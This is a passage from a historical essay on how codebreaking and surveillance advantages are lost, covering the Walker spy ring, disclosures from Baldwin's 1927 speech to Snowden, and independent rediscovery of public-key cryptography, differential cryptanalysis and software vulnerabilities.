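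Rear Admiral William Studeman, a former director of naval intelligence, testified that the messages probably covered ships' positions and operations, intelligence reports, and naval plans and procedures. He could not be certain because the Americans knew at least roughly which keys the ring had sold, but could not know which messages the Soviets had chosen to read.

Many of the messages were probably months old by the time anyone in Moscow read them, and Smith doubts they were of much tactical use. Walker said afterwards that he had mostly supplied expired lists and that the KGB had advised him not to steal current or future ones. But he had an obvious reason to play down what he had done, and the first list he sold was for the following month. Even so, with only two drops a year, future lists could have given the KGB timely access for at most a few months a year.

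Old messages can show how a navy plans and fights, even when they are too old to help a submarine captain find an aircraft carrier. Smith believes the ring did its worst damage by teaching the Soviet navy where its technology and tactics were inferior and what kinds of weapons the Americans would build next. Solomatin similarly told the journalist Pete Earley that Walker had helped the Soviets study "how your military actually thinks". Current keys would have been far more valuable in a war, and the KGB might then have accepted the risk of collecting them more often.

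Heath offers another explanation for the long gaps between drops. According to Crypto Museum's summary, she argues that the KGB first pressed Walker for regular deliveries, probably every two or three months, but wanted them less often from 1970. This could mean that Soviet codebreakers had learned to read some KW-7 traffic without the keys, or that they had found another supplier. NSA had some reason to worry about the first possibility, because it had discovered that codebreakers might be able to attack the KW-7 and KW-37 if a network carried too many messages, and that the Navy routinely sent six times the safe volume.

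Caution is a simpler explanation. Every drop gave the FBI a chance to catch Walker, and a KGB content with old messages had little reason to arrange drops more often. The KGB also accepted key lists from Whitworth for years after 1970, which suggests the lists were still useful.

The ring's effect on the Vietnam War is also uncertain. Kalugin said that North Vietnam benefited from Walker's material, and others have claimed that Moscow passed on warnings of American bombing raids. Solomatin, who later helped decide what intelligence went to Hanoi, said that Moscow shared little and only in general terms, to avoid exposing Walker. His account is plausible, since the Allies had protected Ultra in much the same way. Also, a key that arrived months late could not have given warning of a raid.

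### Haver's suspicions

Some American officers noticed that the Soviet navy knew too much. Its intelligence ships kept turning up at the right place and time to watch exercises and weapons tests. The Soviets reacted with surprising calm to American naval operations near their coasts, as if they already knew what the ships were doing. Soviet ships, submarines and aircraft were also improving much faster than the Americans had predicted.

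Richard Haver, an analyst who became deputy director of naval intelligence, began seeing signs in the early 1970s that something was wrong. He sometimes wondered privately whether American communications were secure, but he had no proof. Smith, in his comparison with the Germans, describes how investigators usually settled on some other explanation for a suspected leak.

Each of Haver's signs could have had an innocent cause. An intelligence ship might reach an exercise early because the Navy held one in the same waters every year, and Soviet designers might have improved their submarines on their own. In 1943 the Americans had settled a similar question by finding an Allied convoy's position in a German message. Haver apparently never had a deciphered Soviet message that repeated something from an American one.

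NSA got one useful warning when it learned that the KGB had set up a department in the late 1960s to recruit foreign code clerks. An internal study correctly concluded that American keys were highly vulnerable to theft, but it did not identify a thief. Few people on the Soviet side could have exposed Walker, because Solomatin had restricted knowledge of the case to a handful of KGB officers.

### The report that the FBI filed away

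The KGB warned Walker from the start never to tell his family what he was doing. Within a year his wife, Barbara, found a grocery bag full of classified documents. He admitted he was a spy and took her along to a dead drop, apparently to make her share the blame. *Decade of the Spy*, a chapter of an American counterintelligence history, says she threatened many times to turn him in. They later divorced, and he was behind on money he owed her.

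In May 1984 Whitworth began writing to the FBI in San Francisco under the pseudonym RUS, offering information about a spy ring. He then lost his nerve, and the FBI could not trace him.

Barbara Walker contacted the FBI that November at her daughter Laura's urging. An agent interviewed her in Massachusetts on 29 November. She described her former husband's confession and the dead drops, and the details matched the KGB's usual methods. But she seemed to have been drinking already, drank a large glass of vodka while he was there, and would not explain clearly why she had waited so long. The agent decided that her story might come from alcohol and resentment and recommended no further action. The Boston office filed his report.

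About a month later, a supervisor found the report during a quarterly check of inactive files and sent it to the FBI's office in Norfolk, where most of the alleged spying had taken place. The office opened an investigation on 25 February 1985. Laura told agents that her father had tried to recruit her in 1979, when she was in the army, and let them record a telephone call in which he encouraged her to rejoin the military or perhaps try the CIA. The FBI then tapped his telephones.

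On the evening of 19 May, agents followed Walker to a country road in Maryland, where he left a package of documents that Michael had stolen from the *Nimitz*. They took the package and arrested him at his motel early the next morning. Whitworth surrendered on 3 June.

Barbara Walker said in a press interview, *Spy Tip Followed Tarot Cards*, that she would never have gone to the FBI if she had known it would lead to the arrest of her son Michael. John Walker had recruited Michael to try to keep the ring going, which might also have kept Barbara quiet if she had known about it. The investigation therefore depended on her not knowing, and on a supervisor who happened to read an old file properly. Whitworth's letters suggest that the ring might not have lasted much longer anyway, though he stopped writing before he had given the FBI enough to find him.

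### What the Navy replaced

A month after the arrests, Admiral James Watkins, the head of the US Navy, said the Navy had the problem "bounded". Yurchenko's report soon made this look too optimistic.

The first step was to change the keys, and the Navy also began to change how people handled them. A retired Navy cryptologist commenting on Schneier's 2005 post recalled that after the arrests it took two people to reach any key, because the keys were kept in a safe inside another safe and nobody knew both combinations. He called this a scheduling nightmare. It would have made it much harder for Walker to copy key lists alone, although two people could still have agreed to copy them together.

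New machines reduced the amount of printed key material. From 1988 the smaller KG-84 replaced most KW-7s, and it could receive a new key over the radio link it protected. For the fleet broadcast, the Navy adopted the KWR-46, which had better electronic key distribution than older equipment, according to Proc (2007). A clerk has less to photograph if the key goes directly into the machine. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, also ordered a 10 per cent cut in the number of people with access to secrets, estimated at 4.3 million across the military and the defence industry, as Blum reports in *Spy Ring: The Untold Story of the Walker Case*.

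### Stolen keys compared with a method

Hut 8 could find a day's settings without a stolen key list, but it lost the U-boats' messages when the Germans changed the machine and the weather book. The Soviet advantage was much less vulnerable to such changes. If NSA had modified the KW-7, Walker or Whitworth would have received the instructions and could have passed them on with the next set of keys. Smith makes the same point about replacing the Navy's cipher systems altogether. The KGB had given Walker a device for reading the wiring of KL-47 rotors, which the Americans regularly changed.

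But each stolen key list worked only for the days it covered, so the KGB needed a continuous supply, which depended on the careers of two men. A posting with less access to keys could reduce the supply, and Whitworth's retirement probably ended it. When the FBI broke up the ring, the Navy could protect new messages by changing the keys, without waiting for new machines, but it could not protect old ones.

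An earlier case shows that such an advantage can also end without anyone discovering it. Joseph Helmich, a US Army warrant officer with money problems, went to the Soviet embassy in Paris in 1963 and sold technical information on the KL-7. He later supplied key lists that allowed the Soviets to read messages from American troops in Vietnam, as Rijmenants recounts. His deliveries stopped in 1966, the year he resigned from the army after losing his security clearance. He did not confess to the FBI until 1981.

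## Public disclosure: from the Soviet telegrams of 1927 to Snowden

In 1948, Moscow had to weigh every cipher change against the risk of exposing its spy Weisband. A government that learns from a newspaper that its ciphers are weak has no spy to protect, so it can change them as fast as it likes. Even so, three public disclosures between 1927 and 1942 had quite different results. A much larger disclosure followed in 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists thousands of the agency's documents.

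### Baldwin reads out the telegrams

Britain's codebreakers read Soviet diplomatic messages for most of the 1920s. In *Experiences 1920-1939*, John Tiltman, one of the codebreakers, recalls a series of Soviet cipher changes that he and his colleagues overcame. He got into one new system in 1921 because a clerk had enciphered the Russian word for "treaty" seven times in the same way. He then discovered that the keys were lines of English verse and traced them to a pocket edition of George Wither, an obscure seventeenth-century poet, in the British Museum's library. After that, the British could read these messages as soon as they arrived.

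On 12 May 1927 police raided the London offices of the Soviet trade delegation and the trading company ARCOS, but did not find the stolen military document they were looking for. The government wanted to break off relations with Moscow anyway, and on 24 May the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, justified this to the House of Commons by reading out Soviet telegrams (Hansard, 1927). In one, Moscow gave instructions about Mikhail Borodin, an agent in China whom Soviet diplomats had described as a private citizen. While reading another, Baldwin remarked that there was "one word missing". This suggested that the telegram had been decrypted, because codebreakers often fail to recover a word, while a stolen copy would probably have been complete.

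The Soviet chargé d'affaires denied that his embassy had sent or received any such telegrams, according to a newspaper report archived in Papers Past. The denial may have persuaded some readers, but Moscow could check the quotations against its own files. The British government then printed the telegrams. The University of Warwick's *The ARCOS raid and the break in Anglo-Soviet relations, 1927* calls publication counter-productive, because the Soviets switched to encryption that Britain could not break.

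That method was the one-time pad, which Tiltman first encountered in 1928 while working in India. Even then, Soviet clerks broke the rule against reuse. They could use a pad twice, the second time backwards, so that 275 random digits covered up to 550 digits of message. The British could still read hardly anything except a few messages in a very standard form. Light Blue Touchpaper's *The two-time pad* describes the pad, even misused this way, as a vast improvement on earlier Soviet ciphers.

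The Soviets had changed their ciphers several times in the 1920s before Baldwin's speech, so they might have adopted one-time pads eventually anyway. But the earlier changes were mostly variations on methods the British knew how to attack, and the switch to pads was much more drastic. Codebreakers at the German foreign ministry also stopped reading Russian diplomatic messages after 1927. Baldwin's speech therefore probably made the change happen sooner, and it may have ended Germany's access too.

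Germany also received a warning in 1927. Two years earlier, Admiral Reginald Hall, who had directed British naval intelligence in the First World War, had let an American lawyer named Amos Peaslee look through about 10,000 old decrypts, apparently in Hall's house. Peaslee was trying to prove that Germany had sabotaged American factories and depots. He copied 264 of the decrypts and gave them to the German government in 1927 as part of a lawsuit.

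NSA's *The Room 40 Compromise* (1960) cites captured German documents showing that the army and foreign ministry began urgent work on their ciphers within weeks. The results included Enigma's plugboard and much wider use of one-time pads. German radio traffic did not change at the time, so the British had no sign of what they had lost until years later. The NSA author was arguing against releasing old decrypts and may have blamed this disclosure too much for the changes. The Poles and the British still broke Enigma with the plugboard, although it made their work much harder.

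### Yardley's book

Herbert Yardley ran a small codebreaking bureau in New York, which the US State and War Departments secretly paid for. In 1921 it decrypted a telegram from Tokyo to the Japanese delegates at a naval conference in Washington. Japan had been demanding seven tons of large warships for every ten that the United States had, but the telegram allowed its delegates to accept six if the Americans pressed them. The American negotiators kept pressing, and Japan accepted six.

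Herbert Yardley's codebreaking bureau closed in 1929 after the State Department withdrew its funding. Yardley needed an income, and on 1 June 1931 he published *The American Black Chamber*, which described the bureau's work and printed some of its decrypts. NSA's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley* reports that the book sold by the thousand in Japan, and that in August the foreign ministry's communications department asked to buy 138 copies to show Japan's embassies how vulnerable their codes were. The ministry soon began replacing its hand ciphers with a machine. In October the US Navy reported "a complete change" in the systems of a foreign naval power, and expected to need its whole staff for at least two years to reconstruct them.

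Yardley's biographer, David Kahn, rejects the claim that the book caused these changes. According to Times Higher Education's *Gambler, thief and rotter, but no traitor* (2005), he argues that Japan was already moving towards machines and would have changed its codes anyway. The dates give him some support, because four months is very little time to design and distribute a cipher machine. The foreign ministry probably used one that the Japanese navy had already developed. But the ministry wanted 138 copies of the book, which suggests that it had learned something from it. The book most likely sped up a change that Japan had already begun to prepare. NSA's *Herbert Yardley* (2018) still states that some nations changed their codes because of the book.

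Japanese officials may also have learned from Yardley himself, before his book came out, that he had read their telegrams. *The Reader of Gentlemen's Mail* (Johnson 2004) describes a Japanese foreign ministry memorandum of 13 June 1931 that mentions a deal to buy copies of decrypts from Yardley for $7,000, apparently in 1930. Kahn thinks officials invented the deal to make the book less embarrassing for them. Johnson thinks the memorandum is authentic, because its author had no reason to expect outsiders to see it. If Johnson is right, some officials in Tokyo already knew what Yardley had read, and the book mainly informed everyone else.

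Kahn also argues that the book ultimately helped the United States. If Japan had kept its old codes until just before the war, American codebreakers would not have faced its cipher machines until then, and might have solved the best of them only late in the war, if at all. Frank Rowlett, who led the team that solved that machine, held the same view. It is reasonable, since the army's codebreakers had practised on an earlier machine since 1936. But it fits badly with Kahn's other argument, that Japan would have adopted machines at the same time without the book. If that is right, Yardley can't be credited with the benefit any more than he can be blamed for the harm.

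The US Navy suffered most of the immediate loss. The State Department had already given up its access to Japanese diplomatic messages by closing the bureau. When Yardley tried to publish a second book based on decrypts, a US marshal seized the manuscript in February 1933, and Congress made it a crime for officials to publish such material. Thomas Dewey, whom Marshall wrote to in 1944, was one of the government lawyers on the case.

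### The *Chicago Tribune* and Midway

On 7 June 1942, just after the Battle of Midway, the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the US Navy had known of Japan's plans in advance, and it listed the Japanese warships. The reporter, Stanley Johnston, had been travelling on a navy transport where officers passed around the contents of a secret message from Admiral Chester Nimitz. The message contained a list of the ships, which Nimitz had got from decrypts. According to HistoryNet, an intelligence officer noticed that the newspaper had misspelled the ships' names the same way as the uncorrected message.

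Johnston's story did not mention codes. The broadcaster Walter Winchell came closer to doing so on 5 July, when he said that "intercepted messages" had twice changed the fate of the civilized world. Two days later he wrote in his newspaper column that the *Tribune* had allegedly revealed the decoding of Japan's secret messages.

The government then drew more attention to the story by trying to punish the *Tribune*. On 7 August the attorney general announced that a grand jury would hear evidence. *Time* pointed out that the newspaper could not have given away a secret by telling Japan where Japan's own ships were, so an attentive reader could work out what the secret was. Prados (2017) explains that Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, refused to let intelligence officers testify because he feared a trial would keep the leak in the news. The jurors never heard about the codebreaking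 and declined to indict anyone. On 1 September Congressman Holland told the House of Representatives outright that the Navy had known the Japanese naval code, according to a report in Papers Past (1942).

Historians disagree about whether Japan noticed any of this. The U.S. Naval Institute (2007) reports that Japan changed its main fleet code on 15 August, only two months after the previous change, and that the Americans needed nearly four months to break the new version. Codebreakers at Pearl Harbor blamed the *Tribune*. Holland had claimed that Japan changed the code three days after the story appeared, but that was too little time to print new codebooks and deliver them across the Pacific. It is more plausible that the story prompted the August change, though Japan had already changed the code in June and might well have done so again for other reasons.

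The historian Elliot Carlson, whom the *Tribune* interviewed for *1942 Tribune story implied Americans cracked Japanese code* (Rosenberg-Douglas, 2017), maintains that the Japanese navy never realized the Americans had broken its code, because it went on using the same system, JN-25. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since when the Allies had proof in June 1943 that Germany was reading their convoy cipher, they replaced it with another of the same type. An FBI investigation supports Carlson more strongly. It found that the Japanese diplomats and businessmen who left for home on 18 June 1942 had had very little access to newspapers. Japan probably missed the story, but the Americans could not be sure of that in August 1942.

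### What Snowden disclosed

*The Guardian* published its first article from Snowden's documents in June 2013, and the stories that followed over several years were widely noticed. They differed from the earlier disclosures because the NSA collected information in several ways rather than relying on a single rival's cipher. Its targets could do much more to counter some of these methods than others.

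Under a programme called PRISM, the NSA obtained foreign targets' emails and files from American companies such as Google and Microsoft, which were legally required to supply them. Encrypting the connection to Google does not prevent this, because Google has a readable copy. A target could move to a service outside the United States, or use end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and receiver have the keys. Few people used end-to-end encryption in 2013, but by 2016 WhatsApp had introduced it for about a billion users. The NSA also collected telephone records from American companies. Callers cannot encrypt the numbers they dial, because the telephone company needs them to connect the calls.

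The NSA and its British partner, GCHQ, also tapped fibre-optic cables. In October 2013 *The Washington Post* reported that they were copying data from the private links between Google's data centres, and between Yahoo's. Google encrypted traffic between users and its servers, but it had been sending data between its data centres unencrypted. It was already encrypting those links when the story appeared, and Yahoo announced that it had finished encrypting its own by the end of March 2014. Users didn't have to do anything, so the changes also protected targets who had never heard of Snowden.

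The documents also described efforts to weaken encryption standards. The best-known case is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers in a US government standard. A computer needs random numbers to create keys, so anyone who can predict them can work out the keys. The method starts with a secret number, *s*, and two published points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. It then repeats two steps:

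1. It multiplies Q by *s* according to the curve's rules, and releases most of one coordinate of the resulting point as random digits.
2. It multiplies P by *s*, and a coordinate of that point becomes the secret number for the next round.

An outsider sees part of *s*Q and cannot normally work out *s*P from it. But whoever chose the two points could have made P equal to *d*Q, where *d* is a number that only he knows. Then *s*P = *s*(*d*Q) = *d*(*s*Q), so he can multiply the released point by *d* to get the next secret number. The method withholds sixteen bits of the point's coordinate, but that leaves him only 65,536 (2¹⁶) possibilities to try. He can then predict all the later numbers.

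Two Microsoft researchers had pointed out this danger in 2007, but the generator stayed in the standard. The standards agency advised against using it in September 2013 and later removed it. Most users could simply switch to another generator once they had found out which of their products contained this one.

Finally, the NSA broke into individual computers and telephones. A spy program on a device can read a message before the device encrypts it, so stronger encryption gives no direct protection. Some attacks used a system called QUANTUM. When a target requested a web page, QUANTUM answered before the real website could and sent the browser to an NSA server. Encrypted web connections make this harder, because the sender of the false answer does not have the website's key. Updating software can also help, but not against a flaw that only the NSA knows about.

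### What internet engineers changed

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a body of volunteers and company engineers, writes many of the technical rules for how computers exchange data. Farrell, Badii and colleagues recall in *Reflections on Ten Years Past the Snowden Revelations* that IETF members had known the surveillance Snowden revealed was possible but had not expected its scale. Many engineers had assumed that watching everybody would cost too much.

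In May 2014 the IETF published a short policy in which it called mass monitoring "a technical attack" and told engineers to design against it where possible. Members exchanged more than a thousand emails before agreeing on the text. Most accepted the principle, but some objected to writing it into the organization's rules. Working groups have since often cited the policy to justify work on privacy.

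The web shows the effect most clearly. In 2013 most of it was unencrypted. In the Firefox browser, between a quarter and a third of page loads were encrypted in early 2014, about 40 per cent at the end of 2015, 58 per cent in mid-2017 and 81 per cent in February 2020. Most mail servers also sent messages to one another in readable form in 2013, but ten years later they encrypted more than 90 per cent of email, by Farrell's account. Encryption between servers protects a message from somebody tapping a cable, but not from a legal demand to the email company, which can still read the copy on its server.

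Engineers also tried to reduce what an eavesdropper can learn without reading messages. Before a browser loads a page, it looks up the website's numerical address in a directory service. In 2013 these lookups were normally readable, and new standards encrypt them. TLS 1.3, a new version of the protocol that protects web connections, hides more of the opening exchange between browser and website. Telephones now often use a random hardware number on local networks, because eavesdroppers could follow a phone from place to place by its permanent one. These changes make traffic analysis harder, but a network still needs a destination address to deliver the data.

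Suspicion also spread to standards that may have been sound. After the scandal over Dual_EC_DRBG, engineers adopted new curves, partly because they worried about others that the same agency had recommended. Farrell thinks the worry was "perhaps ultimately unfounded". The NSA may therefore have made it harder for the US government to promote good encryption.

### Clapper's seven years

In April 2016 James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, said that Snowden's disclosures had accelerated commercial encryption "by seven years". When The Intercept asked where the number came from, he said it was the NSA's, and that what the agency had "forecasted for seven years ahead, three years ago," had already happened.

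If the NSA predicted in 2013 that encryption would reach a certain level in 2020, and it did so in 2016, it arrived four years early, not seven. An acceleration of seven years would require a forecast for 2023. Clapper may have been speaking loosely, but the NSA's forecast is the only basis he gave for the seven-year figure.

Even a gain of four years would be hard to attribute to Snowden. Clapper used the NSA's forecast to estimate how fast encryption would have spread without the leak, and that forecast may have been wrong. Amie Stepanovich of Access Now, a digital rights group, told NBC Bay Area that Clapper was "speculating on what would have happened if what happened didn't happen."

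Free certificates are the most obvious other cause. Browsers trust a website's encrypted connection only if the site has a certificate, a file confirming that its encryption key belongs to it. Certificates usually cost money and were awkward to install until Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, began issuing them free and automatically in 2015. Its founders started planning it in 2012, before Snowden's disclosures. The Firefox figures rose by about ten percentage points a year in the four years after it opened, compared with perhaps five to eight a year in the two years before. Google also began favouring encrypted sites slightly in its search results in 2014, and its browser later labelled other sites "not secure".

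Farrell, one of the IETF's security directors in 2013, also gives mixed reasons for some of the changes. He writes that engineers began TLS 1.3 mainly because researchers had found ways to attack the older versions, and that the leak influenced how much of the opening exchange they hid. These causes are hard to separate completely, since the outcry over Snowden probably helped Let's Encrypt find sponsors and users. Farrell's co-author Farzaneh Badii concludes only that the disclosures helped speed up the changes. That seems right, and there is no good evidence for Clapper's figure or any other.

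Clapper's estimate also concerns the spread of encryption, not the loss of intelligence. He conceded in the same conversation that any encryption can be broken given enough time and the right technology. The NSA can often get around encryption by hacking the device or asking the company.

### Did jihadist groups change their methods?

Clapper told the Senate in January 2014 that the United States had lost important sources and that terrorists were "going to school" on American methods, as Simeone (2014) reports in *Clapper*. He gave no figures or examples in public. That year, two companies that monitor online threats tried to measure the effect and reached different conclusions.

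Al-Qaeda's supporters had used their own encryption program since 2007, and three jihadist organizations released new ones within about five months of the first Snowden stories. Recorded Future took the timing as evidence that the groups had responded to the leak. Flashpoint Partners studied a longer period and included discussions on jihadist forums. It found that the groups had worried about surveillance for years, that one of them had released an encrypted chat program in February 2013, before the leak, and that interest in encryption did not clearly increase afterward.

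Flashpoint has the better argument on causes, because groups that were already developing such programs might have released new ones in late 2013 anyway. But forums are weak evidence of what a small cell does in private, and neither company could know how many messages the NSA had stopped reading. New software could even have helped the NSA, because a program that almost nobody else uses makes its users conspicuous, and amateurs often make mistakes when they write encryption software.

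emptywheel's *James Clapper's Latest Effort to Fearmonger About Snowden's Damage* (2016) notes that the cell behind the attacks in Paris and Brussels showed almost no sign of using encryption. Its members hid their plans with methods that drug dealers had used long before 2013. This counts against the idea that Snowden's documents were essential reading for terrorists, but it is only one cell, and other groups may have learned more. Clapper himself said in 2016 that the government still could not be certain how much harm the leak had done.

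### Which kinds of collection survived

Tapping cables for readable text suffered most, because a few companies and standards bodies could encrypt the traffic of billions of people at once. The NSA can still record and keep encrypted data, as the US Army kept the Soviet telegrams, in the hope of reading it later. It can also still see a good deal about who communicates with whom.

Collection from American companies grew after the disclosures. The companies were embarrassed but still had a legal duty to supply data, and Congress renewed the law behind PRISM in 2018 and 2024. In annual reports, the director of national intelligence estimated that the government had about 89,000 foreign targets under this law in 2013 and about 246,000 in 2022. These figures do not measure how much the government learned from each target, which end-to-end encryption may have reduced. But the NSA would probably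 not have kept adding targets if the programme had stopped producing useful intelligence.

The bulk collection of Americans' telephone records ended for political reasons. Congress stopped it in 2015 and left the records with the telephone companies, and the NSA gave up the replacement programme in 2019. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who helped *The Guardian* interpret Snowden's documents, overlooks this when he writes in his essay for Farrell and colleagues that the government's legal powers "haven't been restricted in any way". He is more persuasive in his broader judgement that the NSA cancelled a few programmes and remained as aggressive as before in both mass and targeted surveillance.

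The NSA also continued hacking, though it had to replace many of its tools. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some of them. Schneier, who blames Russia, considers that leak worse than Snowden's. He thinks that by 2023 the NSA had rebuilt its abilities and outsiders could again only guess at them. Most of Snowden's documents dated from 2012 or earlier, so by then they were of little use to targets trying to avoid NSA surveillance.

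## Independent rediscovery: losing an advantage without a leak

The two Microsoft researchers who warned about Dual_EC_DRBG in 2007 relied only on the published standard, without a spy or leaked documents. A government can keep a discovery perfectly secret and still lose its advantage, because outsiders can study the same mathematics or software. They may publish what they find, get the weakness repaired, or quietly use it themselves.

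### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key. Printing and delivering keys was expensive, and each delivery gave somebody like Walker a chance to copy them. James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, wanted to cut the cost. Schneier (1998) writes in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that Ellis was inspired by an unknown wartime researcher at Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had suggested that the receiver of a call should put noise on the line. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, but the receiver could subtract the noise he had added, so the sender needed no key.

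In 1970 Ellis proposed that written messages could work in a similar way, though he had no practical method. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. It relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while finding the primes from their product is very hard. The version that later became standard works like this, with tiny numbers:

1. The receiver chooses two primes, 2 and 11, and keeps them secret. He publishes their product, 22, and a second number, 3.
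2. He subtracts one from each prime and multiplies the results, which gives 1 × 10 = 10. He then looks for a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when he multiplies it by 3 and divides by 10. The answer is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21, and he keeps it secret.
3. A sender who wants to send the number 4 raises it to the power 3, which gives 64, and divides by 22. The remainder, 20, is the ciphertext.
4. The receiver raises 20 to the power 7, which gives 1,280,000,000, and divides by 22. The remainder is 4.

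An eavesdropper sees 22, 3 and 20, and needs to find the 7. He can find it here because 22 is obviously 2 × 11, but nobody has published a practical way to do the same on an ordinary computer when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

Malcolm Williamson, another GCHQ mathematician, devised a different scheme in 1974. He noted in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* that it required sending three bits for every bit of the message. He also found a way for two strangers to agree on a key over an open line.

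Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published that last method in 1976, along with the general idea of public keys. They knew nothing of GCHQ's work, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. In 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found the equivalent of Cocks's method. GCHQ did not reveal that it had been first until 1997, according to NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*.

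GCHQ seems to have gained very little from its head start. Cocks says in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that the agency seriously considered using his method but decided, correctly at the time, that it was too expensive. In December 1977 Ellis was still writing about possible applications, and many of his colleagues worried that someone could impersonate the receiver. Secrecy may have kept the method from GCHQ's targets for a few years, but they would have found it expensive too. After 1976 GCHQ could no longer decide who used public keys, which eventually became part of the web encryption that made the NSA's cable-tapping harder.

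### Differential cryptanalysis

American codebreakers had more to gain from a method for attacking ciphers. IBM engineers came across it while designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher for banks and other businesses that the US government adopted in 1977. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994), written by one of the designers, describes what the engineers knew.

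DES encrypts 64 bits at a time with a 56-bit key, in sixteen rounds. Each round combines bits of the message with bits of the key and feeds the results into eight tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. A codebreaker who tries to follow a message through these rounds soon loses track of it because he does not know the key bits. In differential cryptanalysis, he follows the difference between two messages instead. DES adds the key bits without carrying, so they cancel out of the difference, as the digits of a one-time pad page do when two telegrams use the same page.

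The S-boxes then change the difference, but not completely at random. Coppersmith gives the example of two inputs that differ by 110100. There are 32 such pairs and sixteen possible output differences, so an even spread would give two pairs for each. In one DES table, eight of the 32 pairs produce the output difference 0010, so a codebreaker who predicts 0010 will be right a quarter of the time. The codebreaker combines such predictions across the rounds, has the target's machine encrypt a huge number of message pairs, and looks for a pair whose final difference matches the prediction. He can then deduce key bits from that pair.

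IBM's team designed DES to make long chains of predictions fail. The team allowed no output difference to come from more than eight of the 32 pairs, and arranged the wiring between rounds so that a difference would disturb at least 1.6 S-boxes per round on average. The best published attack has to predict twelve rounds, or about nineteen S-boxes. If the predictions are independent and each has at most a one-in-four chance, all nineteen succeed less than once in 270 billion tries (4¹⁹). Coppersmith reasonably calls the attack infeasible, because it needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ messages chosen by the codebreaker, or more than a thousand terabytes, all encrypted on a machine that holds the secret key.

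IBM knew all this by 1974. After talks with the NSA, it published the cipher but not the reasons for its design, because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers. Coppersmith writes that this would have weakened "the competitive advantage the United States enjoyed over other countries".

Outsiders found the technique in stages. In 1988 Bert den Boer compared the encryptions of related messages to break a simple version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began their own work the same year, and in 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES without explaining how he did it. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Biham and Shamir's papers soon followed. They say in the preface to their book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, that FEAL motivated the first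 version of their attack. Shortly before the book went to the publisher, Coppersmith told them that IBM had discovered the technique before they did.

As far as anyone knows, the United States therefore had the method to itself for about sixteen years. This could have been a useful advantage, since a capable company designed the FEAL cipher in the 1980s without knowing about the attack. But no public record shows which foreign ciphers, if any, the NSA broke with it. The secrecy also led many people to suspect that IBM was hiding a deliberate weakness in DES. Coppersmith admits to strong opinions on the subject, but Biham and Shamir's figures support him. When the attack became public, DES users did not have to change anything.

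### Measuring rediscovery in software

Two cases are too few to show how often rediscovery happens. Software provides much better evidence because companies keep records of the flaws people report. Intelligence agencies collect zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them, and exploits, which are programs that use one or more flaws to attack a computer.

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study by the American research institute RAND Corporation, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained records of 207 exploits, covering 2002 to 2016, from a private group that develops them. They checked whether anyone else had since made the underlying flaws public, and calculated survival times for 127 exploits with a known discovery date and a clear outcome.

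They could not simply average the lifetimes, because many of the exploits still worked. Instead, they used a method from medical research that multiplies the survival rates of successive periods. Suppose outsiders find the flaws behind 20 of 100 exploits in the first year, so 80 per cent survive. Only 50 of the survivors are old enough to have a second year on record, and outsiders find the flaws behind 5 of those, so 90 per cent survive. The estimated chance of an exploit lasting two years is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent.

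The exploits had a half-life of 5.07 years. A quarter were lost within about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The average life was 6.9 years, though the researchers had to extend the survival curve beyond their data to calculate it. They also estimated that outsiders would find 5.76 per cent of a stockpile in a typical year and 0.87 per cent in 90 days.

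If the hazard rate is constant, as the researchers assumed, an average life of 6.9 years implies a loss of about 13.5 per cent a year, more than twice the reported yearly figure of 5.76 per cent. The results probably differ mainly because the yearly calculation included exploits whose status was uncertain or whose flaws had disappeared when programmers rewrote the software, while the calculation of average life left them out. The yearly figure is also a median of years that varied widely.

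In the group's records, outsiders had found and published the flaws behind 75 exploits, while code rewriting had removed the flaws behind 21. Other exploit developers, however, told Ablon and Bogart that they lost most of their exploits to rewriting, much as the German navy shut out Hut 8 without suspecting anything.

Logan Brown of Exodus Intelligence, a seller of exploits, thought 6.9 years was far too long. He said in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that the average was closer to one year and the maximum three. He gave no data, but he may have been describing a more recent market, with more people looking for flaws.

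*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all serious, in four widely used pieces of software. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if two parties reported it independently.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Found more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (web browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android (phone system) | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
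| Firefox (web browser) | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL (encryption software) | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

More than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Android had 287 serious flaws on record in 2016. A second party would have found about 17 of them at RAND's yearly rate of about 6 per cent, compared with 63 at a rate of 21.9 per cent.

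The first version of the paper had higher figures for both browsers. In *What You See Is What You Get* (2017), Herr and Schneier explained that they had mistakenly counted some duplicate reports from Google's automatic testing system. They also withdrew an attempt to apply their rates to the NSA's stock of flaws, because nobody outside the agency knows which flaws it holds.

### Why the datasets disagree

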